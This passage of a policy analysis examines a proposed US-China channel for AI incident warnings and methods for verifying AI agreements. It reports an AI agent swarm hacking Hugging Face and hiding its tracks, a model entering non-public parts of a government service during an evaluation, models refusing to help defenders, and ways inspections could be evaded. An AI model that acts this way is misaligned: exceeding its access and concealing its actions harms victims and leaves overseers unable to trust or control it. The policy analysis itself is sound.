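*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, gives a more detailed Chinese view. According to the commentary, the two sides still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what to do if a government failed to report. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specific problems in November.

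There is no public sign that they did. Neither the Xinhua readout from Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions the channel. As of 17 November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. Nor has either government said what a message must contain or whether the other side has to answer. Trade officials have moved faster. The two countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group planned to meet soon afterwards, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

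### From detection to follow-up

A warning would have to pass through six steps, and it could fail at any of them.

A private company is usually the first to know about an AI incident. A developer may notice that its model is sending unexpected traffic, or a victim may notice an intrusion without knowing whose model was used. If the model has open weights and a criminal is running it on rented chips, the developer has no records to check and may never find out.

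Companies have reasons to delay reporting an AI incident to the government, including lawsuits, embarrassment and the hope that the problem is smaller than it looks. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to a state emergency office, not to the federal government. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators only four hours to report a major incident. But they mainly concern damage to networks and data in China, so they may not cover a Chinese model that breaks into a foreign company's systems.

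**The decision to warn.** Officials have to decide whether to warn the other government without having all the facts. Intelligence officers may want to watch the incident for longer, diplomats may worry about how an admission will look, and the company involved may object to any disclosure. If the government waits until it is certain, the warning will probably arrive too late.

A useful warning would name the model, describe what it has done and say whether it is still running. It would include technical traces, such as the internet addresses the model is using, so that defenders can block them. It would also state that the government did not order the activity. The warning should leave out the method of attack unless defenders need it, because the recipient could use it too.

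**Confirmation.** An automatic receipt shows only that a machine has received the message. The sender needs to know that an official has read it, understood it and passed it to somebody who can act. Confirmation could fail if the duty officer has no authority to reply, or if the technical terms mean different things in English and Chinese.

First reports of an incident are often wrong, so the country that sent the warning has to correct them and eventually confirm that the incident is over. The country that received it may ask for information the sender won't share, such as the AI company's logs. It might also publish the warning to embarrass its rival, which would make the next warning much less likely.

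If each step worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 26 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it would work about 74 percent of the time. The weakest steps are probably the company's report and the official's decision, which happen before anyone sends a message, though most attention has gone to the line itself.

### Moscow and Washington

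Journalists have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to President John F. Kennedy took about twelve hours to transmit and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it began working that August. Operators tested it every hour, and the Americans sent passages from writers such as Shakespeare so that a test would not look like a real message.

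The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI warning would have much the same purpose, explaining an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusion.

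In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if the objects could create the same risk. Either side could ask the other for information about an unexplained incident.

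The agreement plainly covered a strange object on the radar, but its wording still left some doubt about whether it covered a mistake with a training tape. One such mistake happened in November 1979, when data from an exercise got into the live American warning system and showed a large Soviet missile attack. Staff identified the error within minutes. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Jimmy Carter a worried message a few days later, after the American press had reported the alarm.

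The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a more frequent problem, warships and aircraft harassing each other at close range. It prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set out signals for dangerous manoeuvres and required an annual review, where the two navies went through their complaints mostly out of public view. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

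The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, are probably the best model for an AI channel. Their staff exchange routine messages, such as notices of planned missile launches and information required by arms-control treaties. Under the New START treaty alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Staff who send messages nearly every day know that the equipment works and whom to ask about an unclear phrase.

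In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents too. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this arrangement to warn Russia against interfering with American election systems. Moscow acknowledged the message the next day, but sent its denial only after the election. The equipment worked, but the message was an accusation and probably did not change what Russia did. If Washington used the AI channel to complain about distillation, Chinese officials would soon have reason to treat every American message as another complaint.

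### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The United States said it had used faulty maps. According to Lim and Kok, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for a week.

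On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador spent hours trying to reach officials who would talk to him. China released the crew after 11 days.

The most recent case was on 4 February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Shortly afterwards, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, but Beijing refused. The Chinese defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

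Better equipment would not have helped in any of these cases. Chinese officials below the top leadership are often reluctant to speak before the leaders agree on a position, and Beijing sometimes refuses contact to show anger. Some Chinese strategists also compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage speeding, because American forces might take more risks near China if they knew they could explain an accident by telephone.

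In these crises, in 1999, 2001 and 2023, Washington was calling about something that had already insulted or harmed China, or that China had done itself. But an American company that loses control of an AI model may be able to warn Beijing before any Chinese system is damaged. Beijing would then have a practical reason to read the message, even if it did not want to discuss it.

### A draft threshold

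Officials need a threshold for warnings that excludes most incidents. The technology writer Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) cites figures from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, that include 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If each case led to a message, staff would soon stop reading the messages carefully.

The article also identifies a political obstacle, which is that China does not want the United States alone to define what counts as a serious threat. The following draft avoids some of that dispute by letting each government judge its own incidents. Neither government is known to have proposed it.

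A government would warn the other if a model developed or run by a company on its territory, or a copy of the model's weights, was out of that company's control and:

1. had entered important systems in the other country, or seemed likely to; or
2. was doing something that the other government could mistake for a deliberate attack by a state.

A second rule would let either government ask whether the other's models were involved in a suspicious event, and would require an answer within, say, six hours. The 1971 agreement allowed such questions but set no deadline. The right to ask is useful because the victim of an intrusion often notices it before the model's developer does.

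### Hugging Face, July 2026

Developers share AI models and data on the website of Hugging Face, an American company. Chinese companies publish many of their open-weight models there. In July 2026 an autonomous swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the platform, according to Lim and Kok. Investigators found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done, The Straits Times reported.

In this attack, closed American models refused to help the defenders, probably because a defender's requests can look like an attacker's. Lim and Kok link the incident to more urgent calls for independent safety evaluations and common international standards.

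The case meets the draft's first condition, because the agents were acting outside OpenAI's control. It is less clear that it meets either of the other conditions. Hugging Face is American, so the agents had not broken into a Chinese company. But if they had altered a popular model file, users in China could have downloaded it, and nobody could have ruled that out in the first hours. A cautious official would therefore have sent a short notice, although the draft would not clearly have required one.

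The decision would be easier if the same agents had attacked ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models. Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated American agents inside a major Chinese company, hiding the evidence. They could reasonably have suspected the National Security Agency. Washington could have given them another explanation, and a way to check part of it, by sending a message that named OpenAI, listed the agents' internet addresses and confirmed that the company was shutting the agents down.

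A country could plausibly mistake a foreign AI incident for an attack. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients. Australia is an American ally, so it was unlikely to suspect an attack, but China might have suspected one if the model had entered its health ministry's systems.

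The same example shows how a government could abuse the channel. Its intelligence service could break into a rival's systems and then report that a private company had lost control of a model. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical event as an attack. A government could also mistake an attack for an accident if it believed a false report. A warning should therefore contain technical details that the recipient can compare with its own records.

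Some AI mistakes would not meet the threshold. In spring 2026, an American analyst's chatbot wrongly linked a Chinese merchant ship to nuclear material, and American aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst caught the error. The danger came from people believing the chatbot, not from a loss of control over it. If the Americans had boarded the ship, the two militaries would have needed to talk directly, through the contacts they are negotiating separately.

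### A stolen set of weights

Suppose an American lab discovers that somebody has copied the weights of its best hacking model. The lab has permanently lost control of that copy. If the thieves are criminals, they could use it against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, so the case meets the draft threshold.

A warning would let Chinese officials tell banks and power companies to repair their systems quickly, and order cloud providers to look for customers running an unfamiliar large model. But the United States may not know who the thieves are. If they work for Chinese intelligence, a warning would tell them that the laboratory has discovered the theft, and American investigators may lose their best chance of following them.

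The choice depends on how likely it is that the Chinese government is responsible. Let s be that probability. Let B be the damage that a warning would prevent if criminals took the weights, and C the harm it would do to the investigation if the Chinese government took them. A warning is worth sending if:

(1 − s)B > sC, or s < B / (B + C)

If B is twice as large as C, the United States should warn if it puts the chance of Chinese state involvement below two-thirds. If B and C are equal, the limit falls to one half. After a sophisticated theft, American officials may well put the chance above both limits, so they would tend to stay silent in the cases that worry them most.

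A vaguer message would reduce C. Washington could warn that criminals may have obtained a model able to attack a certain kind of system, without naming the laboratory or explaining how it knew. The thieves might still guess that someone had noticed them, but defenders could start protecting those systems.

Companies would also have to report such thefts quickly, which SB 53 does not require unless the theft causes death or injury. The US government might therefore not learn of a theft until after a criminal had used the model.

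### A discovery that weakens encryption

The AI discoveries behind the National Security Agency's warning of 2 December 2026 are a much harder case for a channel. Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages. Banks in both countries rely on some of the same encryption methods, so both countries could suffer if criminals learned to break them.

The discovery does not meet the draft threshold because the AI did what its developers wanted and nobody lost control of it. A broader threshold could cover any AI result that endangers important systems in both countries. The United States would then have to tell China which encryption to stop using. No intelligence agency is likely to accept that requirement, since the United States might lose the ability to read some Chinese messages.

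An early warning could also make the danger worse. Replacing encryption in payment terminals, industrial equipment and old software takes years. A government that learns which encryption method is weak can search for the attack and use it before other countries have changed their systems. Even if the warning left out technical details, that government's researchers would know where to look.

One reason to warn the other side is that such secrets may not last. If a Chinese laboratory could repeat the discovery after about eight months, the lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek, the United States' advantage would be fairly short, though it could use that time to read messages it had already recorded. Secrets can also leak. The National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years for its own use. Hackers obtained the agency's attack code and published it in April 2017.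 The next month the WannaCry attack, which relied on that code, disrupted hospitals in Britain and universities and petrol stations in China.

American officials have a procedure for deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret or tell the company that can repair it. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and has barred anyone from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. These systems direct information towards repairs or towards the state, and neither was designed to help a rival government.

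A public warning is more realistic. The American agency's statement of 2 December was available to Chinese banks as soon as it was to American ones, and it did not reveal the method of attack. Both governments could promise to warn the public when a widely used form of encryption was no longer safe, while keeping the attack secret. The promise would be weak, because each government would still decide when to speak, but neither would have to advise its rival privately.

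### Whether anyone would use it

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only that both sides admit they share vulnerabilities, not that they have strategic trust. Agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures could help them establish the facts and each other's intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also thought such a measure was easily achievable, but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively.

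The history supports both of them. The two governments agreed to the channel within days of Washington proposing it, and the promise required almost nothing of them. But a warning about a company's mistake is embarrassing and partly benefits the rival. Chinese officials have publicly criticised the dangers of American models, so Washington could expect them to quote any warning it sent. Beijing would have the same worry about American officials, who already describe Chinese models as dangerous.

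The channel would probably work better if officials used it for ordinary business. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Staff at the Soviet-American risk reduction centres had this habit because they had treaty notices to send. The two AI teams could send a test message every week and exchange short reports on minor incidents that were already public. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

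The teams would also need a rule that a warning is not an admission of fault, and that neither side will publish it without the other's consent. Both governments would have to let a duty officer acknowledge a message without waiting for the leadership, which would address the cause of the unanswered calls more directly than another secure line. China might accept this more readily for a technical office than for a minister, since an engineer's reply carries less political meaning.

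### The incident channel under the five tests

The table compares warnings about a model out of control, stolen weights, and a discovery that weakens encryption.

| Test | Model out of control | Stolen weights | Weakened encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Little effect on relative position | Passes | Mostly passes | Fails |
| Compliance that can be seen | Partly | Mostly fails | Fails |
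| Authority able to commit | Needs duties on companies | Needs duties on companies | Needs the intelligence agencies |
| Separability from chips | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Neither government wants a confused response to an accident, and neither gains much by hiding an accident that the other will probably discover. A failure to warn is hard to detect at first, but the victim of an attack may later trace it to a particular model and ask why nobody gave a warning. In the repeated game, the gain from cheating is therefore small. If the payoff from cheating, T, is 3.2 instead of 4, even the less patient government, with a discount factor d of 0.5, keeps the bargain when the chance of detection is only 10 percent.

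The main weakness is a lack of authority. Bessent can promise to pass on warnings, but only about incidents that OpenAI or Anthropic has told him about. A federal rule requiring developers to report a model acting outside their control within 24 hours would improve the channel more than a new telephone line would. China could adapt its existing four-hour rule to cover a model's actions abroad. Each country could make its change without the other's consent.

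The chip dispute is the smallest obstacle. The two governments agreed to the channel about two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation, and while Washington was keeping chips off the agenda. A warning about a runaway model would be equally useful to Beijing whether chip controls were tight or loose. Before Trump and Xi meet in Miami, each government could at least name an office and a duty officer, and send one test message.

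## How each side could check the other

A government that breaks a promise about AI can look the same from abroad as one that keeps it. The chance that the other side notices a breach (q in the repeated game) depends on what evidence the breach leaves.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| To shut out certain users | An excluded buyer gets an account | The other government, by sending test buyers |
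| To guard the weights | Usually none until somebody uses a stolen copy | Perhaps nobody |
| To test a particular model | The tested file differs from the one the company uses | An inspector who can examine both |
| To have a person take a military decision | Logs that the armed forces write themselves | Only the armed forces |
| To report an incident | Traces on the victim's computers | The victim, perhaps weeks later |

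Outsiders can most easily check a promise about an activity they take part in, as customers and victims do, but no outsider takes part in a military decision. A drone may record that an operator approved an attack, but its owner can edit the record, and no army will let a rival read it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rated rules on AI weapons as having "very limited" verifiability today and "limited" verifiability after five years of serious work.

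It is also harder to check that a government has not done something than that it has. Inspectors can disprove a government's claim to have no secret models by finding one, but they cannot prove the claim even after many inspections that find nothing.

### Why a data centre is easier to find than a file

Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, and the copy, unlike plutonium, gives off no radiation. Inspectors could visit every data centre in China and still not know whether an engineer kept another copy in a safe.

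Training or running a frontier model at large scale is much harder to hide because it uses so much electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Google Omaha* that one Google data centre in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so a site with 100,000 chips would need roughly 120 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes.

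Epoch AI's staff find these sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then estimate each site's capacity from details such as building permits and cooling equipment. Outsiders can study Chinese sites too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a 6 November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

Hidden sites are still possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that about a million would remain untraced after further work. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later might use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. A government would struggle to hide even 100,000 chips, but the other side could not rule it out completely.

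The two governments could check a limit on very large training runs far more easily than a limit on research, because small experiments are almost impossible to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

### What an inspection gives away

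Governments could see much more by letting each other's inspectors in, but inspectors also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. They model a bargain between a state that could arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. Monitoring must give the rival a good enough chance of catching a breach without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes dangerously weaker in a conflict. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two states cannot reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

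Suppose that spying alone would catch 20 percent of breaches and that a deal needs 50 percent. Visits to half of a country's data centres would be enough, but if the country could safely open only a quarter of them, the deal would fail.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might expose its weaknesses. The most successful limits of that time covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

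Inspecting an AI data centre could expose secrets because one building may serve online shopping, scientific research and intelligence work. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that an inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn which sites do national security work, where a country's computing bottlenecks are, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. The inspector's government could keep the data and analyse it again years later with better AI. Better sensors can therefore make a deal harder to reach. Vaynman raised this possibility more generally in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

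One way to limit what an inspection reveals is to measure only what the agreement covers. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has yet built a comparable instrument for AI. Daley wants any monitoring system to keep the compliance result separate from all other information, and to let the inspected side check what information has left its facility.

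Even with better instruments, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

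### Declarations, power readings and visits

Most proposals begin with declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners of large clusters report their chips in confidence, and that the users report what they ran on them. "Large" here means roughly thousands of chips working for several months. A declaration does not reveal a violation by itself, but once a government has filed one, any large site missing from it is a breach, and the other side does not have to prove what the site is for. The two governments could exchange lists of sites soon if they wanted to. Reports on how companies use the chips are much more sensitive because they would include model weights, data and code.

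Power meters inside a data centre could show whether the chips did more computing than the declared jobs required. This would catch a company that hid a training run among ordinary customer requests. Baker and colleagues think such sensors could be added to existing sites, but the methods for interpreting the readings are unfinished and leave a margin of error.

At a site as large as the one in Omaha, a 5 percent error in power readings would hide the work of about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, those chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025. Power readings could therefore expose a site that devoted half its chips to a secret project, but might miss one that used a small fraction of them over a long period.

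On-site inspections need the least new technology. Inspectors could count chips, check seals and cameras, and look for rooms missing from the plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such access can often replace technical tools that are not ready. Permanent and surprise inspections both have precedents. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse. No member has ever used that right, according to Scher, which suggests that governments hesitate to accuse each other of violations even when a treaty allows it.

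### Hardware that reports what chips do

A chip could help check its owner's claims. Baker and colleagues describe a chip that would start only with approved software and would sign a digital certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Some chips already have an early form of another feature, confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic.

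Certificates would give more precise evidence than any other method, and could reveal an undeclared training run inside a declared site. But a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this type. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Harack and colleagues expect new features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

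The two governments would also have to trust the chips' makers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. Beijing is unlikely to accept a reporting system inside American chips, and Washington would be equally wary of one inside Huawei's.

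Devices outside the chip avoid some of this suspicion. A network tap would sit on the cables between chips and record a random sample of the traffic, which analysts would compare with the declared work. Both countries could design the taps together, publish the plans and take apart randomly chosen ones to check them. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the strongest taps would require companies to redesign hardware next to the chips, and full coverage could take millions of devices. Several months may be enough for a trial at one site, but it seems optimistic for installation across two countries.

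Both groups also want a secure place to analyse the results. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two governments would build and guard together. Each side could bring in secret data or tests, and only the results would leave. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification methods vary in maturity and need more testing with companies and public authorities.

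### Re-running part of a training run

Training consists of many small updates to the weights. If an inspector has the data, the code and the weights from before an update, repeating the update should give the same result. The inspector can therefore check a random sample of updates instead of repeating months of work.

Liu and Sharma (2026) built such a system in *Training Witnesses*. It records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a fingerprint of the data, and links the records so that changing one later breaks the chain. It then replays randomly chosen updates. On a model with about 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

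An inspector can catch extensive cheating by checking a small sample. If the inspector replays 1 percent of updates and a company has falsified 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 500 false updates, the chance exceeds 99 percent. An inspector would almost certainly catch a company that secretly trained a model on hacking data for thousands of updates, if the replay is reliable and the company could not predict the sample.

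Liu and Sharma designed the system to check scientific claims, and verifying a treaty would be much harder. A model with a trillion parameters is about 500 times larger than the largest they tried. Their fast version also relies on protected software that runs on the trainer's own machines, and it works only if the trainer cannot alter or imitate that software, which a state intelligence service might well be able to do. Replay checks only the training that a company has declared, so it would miss a second run in another building.

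### A fingerprint for a model

A simpler technique, the cryptographic commitment, can show that testers received the right model. A commitment is a short string that ties its maker to a particular file. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it must be hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that the maker cannot later produce a different file that fits the same string.

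Suppose an American developer agrees to have its new model tested before release. It computes:

C = H(W, r)

W is the weights file, and r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret. H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change to a file is obvious.

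The check would then have four steps:

1. On 1 March the developer publishes C. For a one-terabyte file, the calculation takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second.
2. On 10 March the developer brings W and r to a computer that both sides have inspected and disconnected from outside networks.
3. The inspector's software calculates the string again and compares it with the published one.
4. If the two match, the inspector runs the agreed tests on that file. Only the results leave the room, and both sides watch as the computer's storage is destroyed.

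The developer cannot swap in a weaker model on 10 March, because finding two files with the same string would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. The random number stops an outsider with a suspected copy of the model from using C to confirm that it is genuine. Because AI is now finding weaknesses in some cryptographic systems, an agreement should let the two sides replace the hash function.

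A match proves only that the inspector tested the file the developer had committed to. The developer could have a second, more dangerous model in another building and never publish a string for it. The match also does not show that the weights are secure from theft, since a stolen copy would produce the same string.

It also doesn't show which model customers receive. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a possible check. The provider commits to its model and keeps a record of each answer, which takes about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and, after receiving an answer, asks for proof that the committed model produced it. The provider does not know in advance which customers are auditors, so it cannot use the committed model only for them.

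Honest companies could fail the test if it were carelessly designed, because developers often compress a model before offering it to the public, and the compressed file has a different string. Companies would have to commit to every version they use, and testers would have to examine any version that might behave differently.

Cryptographic commitments are still worth pursuing for an agreement on testing. They require few resources and use standard methods, and the two governments could try them on a small open-weight model without exposing any secrets.

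### Staff who report breaches

Employees may know about a breach that no instrument can detect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A secret project would need fewer people, but some of them would probably know it was illegal.

A good whistleblower programme would give staff a safe way to report violations and a reason to do so. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If inspectors met every employee regularly, managers could not tell from the meetings who had reported something.

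Reporting by employees could begin sooner than most hardware checks, but it would be hardest to arrange in China, where Washington most wants it. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret project would risk prosecution for espionage unless Beijing had explicitly allowed such reports. An American engineer might have similar worries about speaking to Chinese inspectors. Each government could let employees report a short list of breaches, and nothing else, to a joint office, though few people would trust that protection at first.

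There may also be fewer possible witnesses as AI does more of the research, because a government could then run a secret project with a few loyal engineers.

### Combining the methods

Several weak methods used together can be much more likely to catch a breach than any one alone. If three methods each have a 30 percent chance of catching a breach, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. That is more than the 50 percent that even the less patient government needed in the repeated game with its original payoffs.

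However, a government planning to cheat would look for the route that inspectors monitor least well. If they would catch 90 percent of secret training runs at declared data centres but only 20 percent at hidden ones, the government would build a hidden data centre, and spending more on inspecting the declared sites would hardly help. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend judging a verification system by its weakest part.

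Each side also has to detect cheating early enough to respond. This matters most for ambitious proposals, such as the one by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a milder version, in which two countries stop making their AI models more capable but continue to acquire chips. The follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model if it cheated at the beginning, but less than six months if it cheated after two years of growth in computing power.

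The leader must spend more on monitoring as this time shrinks. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. These figures depend on assumptions about the two countries. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it reveals, so a real pause might fail sooner.

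Harack and colleagues thought it impossible to verify rules on data-centre computing with the tools that existed in 2025, but possible after five years of serious effort. If both estimates are roughly right, governments that wait for a crisis before developing these tools will not have them in time for a pause, so joint trials make sense even if neither government currently wants any limits.

### Promises that need no inspection

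Some promises need no inspectors because each government would keep them anyway. These include keeping nuclear weapons under human control, securing laboratories against ordinary thieves, and warning of accidents that the victim would probably trace to their source. Sharing testing methods needs no inspection either, because each side can try the methods it receives.

Other promises need no inspectors because a breach, such as suddenly cutting off service or releasing a model's weights early, would be public.

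Each government might gain by breaking a promise not to steal model weights or a limit on secret training, and could hope to hide the breach.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons shows the risk of assuming that a rival has the same reasons for restraint. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, partly because President Richard Nixon's advisers saw little military use for it. The convention set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

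Before relying on the other's self-interest, each government should look for evidence that the other would act the same way without an agreement. China's proposed controls on exports of AI hacking tools are such evidence, because Beijing drafted them for its own security. They make a Chinese promise to keep these tools from foreign criminals more credible, but they are little evidence of whether China's own intelligence services would stop using them.

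## Whether calling models national assets helps the two sides agree

A promise that needs no inspectors depends on what each government believes is in its interest, and how officials talk about frontier models is one clue to those beliefs. Reuters wrote in July 2026 that China, like the United States, was now treating the most advanced AI as "a critical national asset that needs controls". If both governments think of their models this way, negotiators may already have some shared terms to start from.

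### Who uses the phrase

The phrase was the reporters' own. In the Straits Times version, they used it to sum up the American order of June and Beijing's talks with its companies, and they quoted no official using it. Two weeks later, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) described both countries as coming to see AI as "strategic infrastructure" in need of national control. Both descriptions fit what the governments had done, but they don't show that American and Chinese officials share a concept.

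Official documents in both countries use similar language about data. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called high-quality data a "national strategic asset". In 2015, China's State Council had described data as a basic strategic resource of the nation (国家基础性战略资源).

On AI itself, the two governments' terms are further apart. Trump's executive order of January 2025 aimed at "global AI dominance". China's national AI plan of 2017 called AI a strategic technology (战略性技术) that would lead the future, which a government could say whether or not it wanted to win. Xi has also said that AI can be an international public good (国际公共产品). That is nearly the opposite of a national asset, and American policy under Trump has no equivalent. But his statement is an imperfect guide to Chinese conduct, since Beijing drafted export restrictions on some AI technology a year and a half later.

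Translation adds another difficulty. The usual Chinese word for an asset is 资产, and Chinese law uses 国有资产 for assets that the state owns, such as its shares in oil companies. If a joint text called Alibaba's models 国家资产, "national assets", the company's lawyers might wonder whether the state was about to take over the models. An American reader would probably give the English phrase a much vaguer meaning.

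### Four meanings of "asset"

In English, an asset can be property, a source of advantage, something dangerous that someone has to guard, or something the state answers to others for. A government would want different things from the talks depending on which meaning it had in mind.

| Meaning | Who loses if a model is stolen | What a government would seek |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The owner | Compensation and an end to copying |
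| Source of advantage | The country whose lead shrinks | A bigger lead |
| Dangerous thing to guard | Anyone the thief might attack | Security standards, perhaps joint ones |
| Thing the state answers for | Other countries, if the thief harms them | Agreed duties, and an explanation after an accident |

American complaints about distillation are based on the idea that models are property. This makes distillation a dispute between an owner and an alleged thief, so Beijing would have to accept the accusation before it could discuss a remedy.

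American companies often write about AI as a source of advantage. In an essay on the state of the competition in 2028, Anthropic described the present task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". A government that values its models mainly for the advantage they give has little to offer a rival, because any limit on the models would reduce that advantage.

Bessent was closest to the third meaning in May, when he proposed a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*). A thief who takes a dangerous model from either country threatens both, so each has a reason to care how well the other guards its models.

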